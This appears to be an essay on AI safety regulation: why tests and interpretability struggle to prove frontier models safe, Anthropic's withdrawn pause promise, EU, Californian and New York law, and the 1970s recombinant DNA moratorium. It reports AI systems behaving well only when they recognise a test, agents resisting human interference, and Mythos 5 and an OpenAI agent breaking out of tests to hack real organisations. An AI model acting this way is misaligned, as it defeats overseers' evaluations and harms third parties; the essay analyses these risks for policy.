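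Now suppose the system is a highly capable agent. If it does well on the tests, premise 3 is false and the developer has to give up the argument. If it does badly, nobody can tell whether it was unable to do better or chose not to. The developer could argue instead that the agent is trustworthy because it has behaved well in thousands of tests. But a dangerous agent that recognised the tests would also behave well in them, so good behaviour in tests doesn't show that the agent will behave well in use.

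In a hypothetical case, reviewers initially think there is a 10% chance that the agent is dangerous. A clean result cuts that chance to about 5% if the tests would expose a dangerous agent half the time. If a dangerous agent would always recognise the tests and pass, the chance stays at 10%, however many tests the developer runs.

### Why tests cannot establish a very small risk

There would be a problem even if models never recognised a test. Suppose that a model goes through 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is

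(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰,

which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1 in 1,000. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is about three divided by the number of trials.

Proposed thresholds for catastrophes are far lower. Wasil and colleagues suggest 1 in 100,000 both for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and for loss of control. If that threshold applied to each use of a model, 300,000 trials without a failure would be enough. But a regulator would presumably care about the risk per year. If people use a model a billion times a year, keeping the yearly risk below 1 in 100,000 requires a failure rate below 1 in 100 trillion per use. Testers would need 300 trillion trials without a failure, which would cost $3 trillion at one cent each.

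A developer can reach a lower risk estimate by arguing that several things would have to go wrong at once, as reactor analysts do. But an AI agent that wanted to get past its safeguards could look for a way to defeat them all, so assuming that the failures are independent would be even less safe than it is for a reactor.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If the model recognises 40% of the trials as tests and behaves well in those regardless of how it would behave in real use, only 1,800 trials provide any information, and the limit rises to 1 in 600. If the model recognises all of them, the trials set no limit.

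Numerical thresholds could still help make disagreements visible. Anthropic states its claims in terms such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", and a regulator cannot tell whether "unlikely" means 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. A required number would at least force a developer to say how much risk it is asking everybody else to accept. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that governments would also have to build the expertise to check such claims.

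### Looking inside the model

If a model's behaviour is unreliable evidence, one alternative is interpretability, which means examining the computation that produces the behaviour. Wasil and colleagues propose an exam for it. Testers would prepare, say, 100 models that give identical answers on a set of inputs, but an unknown number would have learned to ignore instructions whenever nobody was watching. The developer would have to identify the deceptive models using only its interpretability tools. Passing would be impressive, although deception planted by testers may be easier to find than deception that arises by accident.

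In 2024 Wasil and colleagues knew of no interpretability result that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety. Interpretability tools have since become useful for weakening such a case. The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 came from readings of the model's internal states, which can reveal that a model suspects it is being tested even if it never says so. Showing that a model has no harmful aims is much harder, because tools that find none may have missed them.

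The "guaranteed safe AI" proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues aims for mathematical proof, which would avoid this problem where it was possible. Researchers can already prove some narrow properties of AI models, such as that small changes to an input will not change the output. They can also attach proofs to computer code, so that a user can check that a program meets its specification before running it. Both kinds of proof require a short, exact statement of what is to be proved. Nobody has such a statement for "does not help anyone build a biological weapon", which depends on chemistry, on what the user already knows and on what happens after the conversation ends. Better proof-finding tools, including AI ones, would not provide one. For now, a safety case could use proof mainly for components such as the software that confines a model.

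### Agents that nobody can safely test

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell concluded in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that no safety case would be good enough for some systems. They discuss agents that choose whichever plan best serves a goal over a long period. Such an agent has a reason to stop people from interfering with its goal and, if it is capable enough, to behave well until it can stop them.

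Testers face a dilemma because giving the agent a real opportunity to escape human control is dangerous, but in a safe test without that opportunity, the agent may notice the difference and behave accordingly. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and should control the resources needed to build them.

Testers faced a mild version of this dilemma in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer provides internet access as standard in these tests, which makes them safer but less like real use. The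 incident supports Cohen and colleagues' point that realistic tests can do damage, though Mythos 5 may be nothing like the agents they had in mind.

The main difficulty with their proposal is deciding which systems it covers. Developers increasingly train language models by rewarding them for completing long tasks, so a ban on capable long-term planners might now apply to ordinary frontier models.

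### A ban or a formality

Critics of affirmative safety object that nobody can yet meet the standard. Miotti, who advocates it, admits that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". Regulators would then either have to refuse every sufficiently capable system, which amounts to a ban, or approve paperwork that nobody can judge.

Some of the people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case warn that developers work under time pressure and use AI to write documents, so a coherent safety case no longer proves that any human understands the risks. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose requiring decision-makers to show that they can explain the safety case, challenge it and use it to make predictions. They have designed tests for this but have not yet given them to anyone. In *Clear,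 Compelling Arguments*, Feakins (2026) finds that the safety cases drawn up by AI alignment researchers have significant limitations compared with established practice in other safety-critical fields.

Outside review has also depended on what companies allow. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Anthropic supplied extensive private data for METR's review of automated research, published two weeks later, and METR had the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything. A law could make such terms compulsory.

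The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has made the most detailed recent case against relying on safety cases. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises one scheme for pacing (deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities). Under this scheme, a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy. If it fails, it must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

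Westover first imagines a magic box that always correctly predicts whether deploying a model would cause direct harm, and argues that relying on it would still be a mistake. A company can discover dangerous techniques and have them stolen without deploying anything. Waiting to stop until a model is dangerous is like driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be worse than expected. Other companies and countries would have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas slowing down now would prove that a company is serious. Companies might also avoid releasing models, or avoid running tests in which the models could misbehave, and then the public would know less about what AI can do.

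Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on ad hoc judgement while facing strong pressure to let development continue. Companies would probably continue dangerous development with the auditors' approval. Westover also mentions the opposite risk, that auditors halt work for too long and an adversary overtakes the United States, but considers it less important.

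Governments could instead set limits that don't require judging each model. For example, they could forbid companies to use models less than six months old for AI research, or restrict the computing power used for that research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap on computing for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. They expect this would probably not be enough. Westover would use the time to improve security, develop a science of risk assessment and seek an international ban.

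Some of these objections apply only to a narrow scheme that begins at deployment. The procedure that Miotti and Wasil and colleagues describe begins before training, and Wasil and colleagues include information security, safety culture and emergency planning in the safety case. A regulator could therefore refuse a training run because the resulting model would be too easy to steal. Amodei's proposals also cover training, internal use and security. Starting before training also helps with the braking problem, though it does less to persuade rivals that anyone will stop.

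Westover's doubts about judging the evidence are harder to answer. One reply is to accept that the rule may work as a ban. The rule is meant to make everyone wait if nobody can show that a system is safe, and less capable systems could still pass by showing that they are unable to cause serious harm. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that the standard is too strict, but it doesn't help if the regulator gives in to pressure and approves the system anyway.

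Another reply is that regulators can start before the science is mature. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend starting with broad duties, such as a requirement that frontier AI be safe and secure, under close supervision. Specific rules would follow as knowledge improved. Nuclear regulators also started before they could calculate the risks, but they understood the physics. Broad duties also leave plenty of room for the pressure that Westover fears. Schuett and colleagues assume regulators have limited expertise and say building it up is urgent.

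In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* called a well-implemented risk-based regime "ideal" but considered it vulnerable to government malice or incompetence. Lifland, who also writes for the group, supports giving the government power to block training and releases, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether to rely first on evidence of safety or on a cap on research computing. A government could do both, which seems better than choosing one. A cap still works when experts disagree about a model, while a demand for evidence may uncover problems that a cap would not address, such as a model that is online when everyone thinks it is not.

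## What laws and companies have required since 2023

No government yet requires AI developers to prove that a system is safe before training it. Anthropic came closest with a promise about its own models, which it made in 2023 and withdrew in February 2026. The laws passed since 2023 mostly require developers to assess risks and publish how they do so. The European Union's AI Act is the strictest of these laws, but even it lets a company put a model on the market without anyone's approval.

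### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build more powerful models before it could put in place the safeguards that their AI Safety Level required. These levels were loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put its models of that time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Some of each level's safeguards, mainly security against theft, had to be in place before training continued, and others before anyone used the model.

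To avoid crossing a threshold by accident, Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It aimed for tests that would give a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. For example, if the danger began at 600 units, the warning should come at about 100. A model that passed at 99 units would be tested again by 396, well before it reached 600.

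If a test gave a warning before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the test proved too cautious, Anthropic could replace it and resume. Otherwise it would wait until the safeguards were in place. If a model had already crossed the threshold, staff would lock down its weights and executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

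The first version of Anthropic's policy did not quite require affirmative safety, because training continued until a test gave a warning. The second version, in October 2024, came closer by requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the dangerous thresholds. Anthropic judged the evidence itself under both versions.

The promise also had exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed for loosening its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state being on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version had a broader exception, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. It would then admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. The board could also revise the policy at any time.

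Anthropic nevertheless presented the pause as a serious commitment. Its response to the British government, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, called the pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force from May 2025, still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

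### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic dropped the promise from the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. It gave competition as its main reason. If one developer paused while others carried on, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

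Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Dangerous capabilities were harder to recognise than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those results did not show that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time a longer laboratory study finished. American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for the higher levels. The research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

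Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic might reach the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect its models from state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something with a similar effect. The old rule might have required this, but he did not think Anthropic should do it alone. He also believed that the old rule put pressure on the company's risk assessments, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would have such serious consequences.

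Affirmative safety would have required Anthropic to wait after biology results this inconclusive. Anthropic did add the level-3 safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, but it went on to develop more capable models.

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The requirement to make a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained is among the measures for the whole industry. The company still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, for as long as the lead lasts. It also promises a delay if all its close competitors can make strong arguments for the safety of their own models and it has yet to match them. It kept its existing safeguards and promised a public risk report every three to six months.

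### What the critics said

Many people who had believed the promise felt misled. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic broke promises others had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to his mast. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger later replied that he had been describing what the conditions were, and had not claimed that they would never change.

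Neither Mowshowitz nor Habryka thinks Anthropic should have paused just because it had said it would. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks the company should never have published it. Mowshowitz would rather the company withdraw the policy openly than quietly break it later.

Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, reached a similar view after a "rather negative" first reaction. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think the risk reports partly make up for the change. Their sharpest criticism is that Anthropic's own reasoning, that no company can reasonably stop alone, implies it should push much harder for regulation.

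The promise had some effect while it lasted. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have built such strong protection against certain kinds of misuse without the policy, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic describes the cost of its level-3 safeguards as reasonable. It dropped the promise before reaching the next level, when it looked as if that level might require stopping. This is only one case, but other companies have the same rivals and have made weaker promises or none, so there is little reason to expect better from them. A company can still slow down by choice, as Anthropic did when it postponed a training run in November 2026, but others cannot rely on it to do so.

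Making promises conditional on what rivals do is more honest, but if each company will hold back only when it sees the others holding back, they might all hold back or all carry on. In either case, no company would have a reason to change course alone. If they are all carrying on, a law can change that by requiring all of them to hold back at once, at least within its jurisdiction.

### The EU AI Act

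The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can fall into this group because its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk. Under *Article 55*, the developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

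Developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model. Officials may therefore hear about it before training ends, but the developer does not need their permission to continue.

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closer to a safety requirement. Most of the relevant developers have signed it to comply with the Act. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model's development (including training), release or use only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. However, each company defines "acceptable" and decides whether its own model qualifies.

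The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Under *Article 92*, its AI Office can now evaluate a model and demand access to it, including the source code. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a developer reduce risks, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. A developer that ignores a request can be fined under *Article 101* up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

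This power to say no is real, but it comes late and puts much of the burden of proof on the regulator. For example, the Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only after its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so a developer whose evidence is merely inconclusive can keep selling the model.

The first test of these powers concerns events before release, namely the break-ins during Anthropic's security tests and a similar case in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Among other things, the office asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

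It is unclear whether the Act covers such tests. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and some lawyers conclude that it does not cover the tests. The Commission, however, says in its guidelines that a model's life cycle, and with it the duty to manage risk, begins with the main pre-training run. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was preparing formal investigations in early December and might open them that month or in January. According to the article, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Act does little to regulate the period in which a company could first lose control of a model.

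### California, New York and the White House

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and regularly summarise the risks of using its models internally.

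SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a model, but the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than 2% of the compute cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, which is around $70 million at Heim and Koessler's optimistic prices.

Under SB 53, courts can enforce a developer's published framework, but developers write their own frameworks and may change them if they publish their reasons. Anthropic keeps a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy such laws, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

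The RAISE Act, as New York legislators passed it in June 2025, would have gone further than California's law by forbidding large developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition of amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

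At the federal level there is only a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, so the accord is not specifically about AI that far exceeds human ability. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The auditors will presumably check the companies' internal controls, but minimum standards for those controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

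| | Must the developer show that a model is safe? | Before training or before release? | Who can say no? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 to February 2026 | Partly, and only to itself | Both | Anthropic | Loss of trust |
| EU AI Act | No, but it must assess and reduce risks | Duties begin before release, but their reach over research is in dispute | The Commission, once the model is on the market | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
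| SB 53 | No, but it must publish a safety framework and follow it | Mainly at release, with some reporting on internal use | Nobody | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No, much as in California | Mainly at release | Nobody | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| White House Accord | No, but outside auditors will examine the company | Neither; the deadlines are calendar dates | Nobody | None in law |

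### Proposals for a power to block

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a federal testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and hand over information on request, including code and model weights. Anyone who released such a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. As introduced, the bill would not make release depend on the test results. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which might lead to a stricter system. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, and it will lapse in January unless both houses pass it first.

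In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, Amodei argues that the US government should have explicit power to block the release of frontier models. He describes the laws in California and New York, and a similar one in Illinois, as transparency legislation that made sense while the risks were uncertain but is no longer enough. He wants the United States to regulate frontier AI as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. A government agency or an approved private body would carry out mandatory tests on models above a compute threshold, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three risks grow faster. The government could block a release only if it found the risk unacceptable on one of those four grounds, and there would be protections against political favouritism.

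This partly addresses Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic was not pushing hard enough for regulation, but it is weaker than the aviation rules it borrows from. The FAA certifies a new aircraft design only after the manufacturer shows that it meets the safety standards. In Amodei's detailed proposal, the government acts after an assessment finds unacceptable risk, and it is unclear what would happen to a model whose tests were inconclusive. He writes elsewhere that models should have to meet "high standards of safety", which suggests a rule like the FAA's. The detailed proposal also lets the government block only a model's release, though Amodei's proposals of November 2026 would extend that power to training.

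None of this was federal law by early December 2026. Amodei himself thinks the FAA model may not be enough for long. He writes that future systems may be less like aircraft and more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon, which would call for more aggressive rules.

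## The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974–75

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause partly because its rivals might not pause too. Molecular biologists around the world did pause together for about seven months, from July 1974 to February 1975. Although no law required it, they put off some of the most exciting experiments in their field because a committee of colleagues had asked them to.

### The first gene-splicing experiments

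In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to work with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some newborn animals. She wanted to join its DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. She would then put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, so that the bacteria would copy it.

Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that she mentioned the plan at a summer course. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that the bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene among people and urged Berg to stop the experiment. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he consulted colleagues and suspended the work that winter. By then his laboratory had joined the two kinds of DNA in a test tube, but nobody there put the result into a living cell.

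Splicing soon became much easier. In 1972 Mertz and Ronald Davis showed that a particular enzyme cuts DNA so that the ends stick to one another, whatever species the DNA comes from. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used the enzyme to make new plasmids that multiplied in *E. coli* and carried genes for antibiotic resistance. By October they and another of Berg's students, John Morrow, had done the same with frog DNA.

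Boyer described the first results at a conference in June 1973, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The academy put Berg in charge of a committee. Other scientists were already requesting plasmids, and some planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, according to Time's *Doomsday*. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled.

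### What Berg's committee asked for

On 26 July 1974 the journal *Science* published a letter from Berg and ten other scientists, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- Type 1 was building plasmids that might give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where those strains did not already have it. This included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with the same combination already existed in nature.
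- Type 2 was linking DNA from animal viruses, whether or not they cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

They asked scientists to weigh carefully, but not to stop, experiments that put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, as Morrow, Cohen and Boyer had done with frog DNA. Their concern was that many animal cells contain DNA sequences that also occur in tumour viruses. The rest of molecular biology could carry on as before.

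The moratorium was effectively an affirmative safety requirement. Scientists would wait until the hazards had been better evaluated or until there were adequate methods of stopping the new molecules from spreading. The committee asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, to oversee experiments on the hazards and write guidelines. It also proposed an international meeting early the next year. The signatories admitted that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile research would have to wait.

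Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reaches the same conclusion. Nobody enforced the moratorium, so "universally" presumably means that there were no known violations.

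### How the moratorium ended

In February 1975, about 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The scientists had to decide whether to end the pause and, if so, on what terms. Watson had changed his mind since signing the letter and wanted everyone to get on with their work. On the last night a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research hurt somebody. According to Grace, this frightened the participants and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day.

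The organisers had meant to present the recommendations as their own, without a vote, because they did not expect agreement. The participants insisted on voting and approved them overwhelmingly. Watson and Cohen were among the few who voted against.

In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded that most of the work should go ahead, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. They defined four levels of risk. They said some experiments should still not be done, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and cloning toxin genes.

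The moratorium ended because scientists saw a way to contain the experiments, although nobody had evaluated the hazards much better by then. Berg and colleagues wrote that little was known about whether laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, and even less about how added DNA would affect this. But participants had realised that geneticists could construct bacteria and plasmids barely able to multiply outside a laboratory, which might make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". Scientists went back to work partly because they expected to have these organisms, which were still under development. In the meantime they accepted stricter precautions, and some experiments had to wait until the organisms were ready.

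### Matching containment to risk

The NIH turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines, which it issued on 23 June 1976. In its announcement, the NIH (1976) said they were stricter than the recommendations they replaced. According to Singer's *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977), each permitted experiment needed a level of physical containment, to keep organisms inside the laboratory, and a level of biological containment, so that any that escaped would die out.

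| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard good practice for handling microbes |
| P2 and P3 | Increasingly strict procedures and equipment, such as safety cabinets and, at P3, lower air pressure than in the rest of the building |
| P4 | An isolated facility designed for maximum containment |
| EK1 | An ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*, called K12, which does not usually settle in the human gut |
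| EK2 | A strain or plasmid weakened so that, in laboratory tests, the spliced DNA almost never survives outside special conditions |
| EK3 | An EK2 system whose weakness tests in animals, including humans or other primates, have confirmed |

Suppose a researcher wanted to find a gene in monkey DNA by cutting up all of it and putting the fragments into bacteria. Nobody would know what was on the fragments, and primate tissue might contain viruses that infect people. The guidelines therefore required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so in practice the researcher needed one of the few P4 laboratories. If the researcher then isolated bacteria carrying only the gene of interest, and showed that the inserted DNA contained no harmful genes, work on those bacteria could move down to P2 with EK1. The same experiment with bird DNA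 would have started at P3 with EK2.

The researcher could therefore get looser rules by supplying evidence. But unlike reactor engineers, the NIH's advisers had no way to calculate how likely an accident was. NIH director Donald Fredrickson wrote that they had ended up "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure" (Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*).

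The NIH guidelines kept a smaller moratorium in place, prohibiting six kinds of experiment, including releasing engineered organisms into the environment and spreading drug resistance in ways that could undermine treatment. British guidelines of the same year did not specifically prohibit any experiment.

### Why scientists kept to it

Grace credits informal social pressure, which worked unusually well in these circumstances. The field was small, and its leaders, including the inventors of the techniques, had signed the letter. The NIH paid for most of the American research and was helping to prepare the rules. It did not enforce the moratorium, but a scientist who ignored the moratorium would presumably have faced disapproving colleagues when next applying for a grant.

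The committee had also kept the request small, partly to make it easier to accept. Biologists who deferred these experiments could work on something else, and they knew that a meeting early the next year would reconsider the matter even if no one had proved the techniques safe by then.

Little money was at stake yet, but Stanford applied for a patent on the basic splicing method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Berg knew about the patent application before the Asilomar meeting. Cobb (2025) argues in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that if the other participants had known, self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich quickly.

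The restraint did not last long without formal rules. Fredrickson recalls that by the spring of 1976 the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists", which was one reason he refused to delay the guidelines to allow for an environmental review. A voluntary moratorium of several years might well have collapsed.

### Grants, companies and the city of Cambridge

The NIH enforced its guidelines through its grants. Applicants had to estimate the hazards of their experiments, describe their containment measures and certify that they had suitable facilities and training. Each institution needed a biohazard committee, and the scientists who reviewed grant applications also checked the hazard estimates. Yi mentions that a group at UCSF still broke the rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

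At first the guidelines bound only NIH-supported research (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies soon agreed to apply them, but a company spending its own money could legally ignore them. In 1977 a federal committee concluded that covering everyone would require a new law. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills in 1977 and 1978, but scientists lobbied hard against them and none passed.

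Grace reports that companies followed the guidelines anyway, and more rigorously than most universities, because they had strong incentives and more money to spend on safety. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, gives a less flattering account. Genentech looked for space in industrial South San Francisco partly because it feared other communities would demand regulation. Walter Gilbert, a co-founder of Biogen, did gene-cloning experiments in Britain because he expected the rules in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to delay him. In 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The company assured the public that the bacteria were harmless while its president sampled water from the sewers.

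Cambridge had its own rules because Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory there in 1976. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, asked why the work should take place in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. That summer the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on recombinant DNA work and appointed a review board whose members included clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders. The board wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt", yet in January 1977 it recommended letting the research continue under the NIH guidelines with some extra restrictions. The council made these recommendations law and banned P4 work.

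Biologists complained that Cambridge's rules put them behind their competitors, but Scheffler argues that the rules later helped the industry. When Biogen chose a site in 1980, it preferred Cambridge to neighbouring towns that had not yet debated the issue, and it helped the city rewrite the rules for commercial work. By 2024 ninety communities around Boston had rules on recombinant DNA, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. The rules evidently did not drive the industry away, but it is hard to say how much they contributed to its growth, because Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies in any case.

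### How the evidence changed the rules

Fredrickson writes that the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months of their publication. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely *E. coli* K12 was to become an epidemic germ. But the NIH had included no procedure for changing the rules, and every proposed change went through hearings and legal review. The revision did not take effect until January 1979. It exempted many experiments, reduced containment for others and allowed the guidelines to be abolished if they were no longer needed. According to Grace, the guidelines placed few constraints on research by 2015.

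Some of the evidence came from an experiment that the 1974 letter had asked scientists to defer. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. They worked under maximum containment, so a bad result would have done little harm. Opponents had sued to prevent the study, but a court ruled against them in March 1978. In 1979 the researchers reported that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself.

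### Responsible scientists or a closed circle

Admirers of Asilomar credit the scientists with drawing attention to a danger in their own work, stopping, and returning with rules that they loosened as they learned more. In the half-century since, scientists have used recombinant DNA to make insulin in bacteria, and the technology has caused no known public-health disaster. Berg told Grace that the open process won scientists a lot of public trust, and that having journalists there kept it from looking like a secret meeting. The process also improved laboratory safety when many newcomers to the field had no training in handling microbes.

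The good safety record is little evidence of whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger, because the danger turned out to be almost non-existent. Grace gives a hypothetical case in which organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. The procedures halve the problem if an outbreak causes brief stomach aches, but they only delay the disaster by about a month if the first outbreak would destroy civilisation. The weakened bacteria also turned out to be hardier than their designers had believed.

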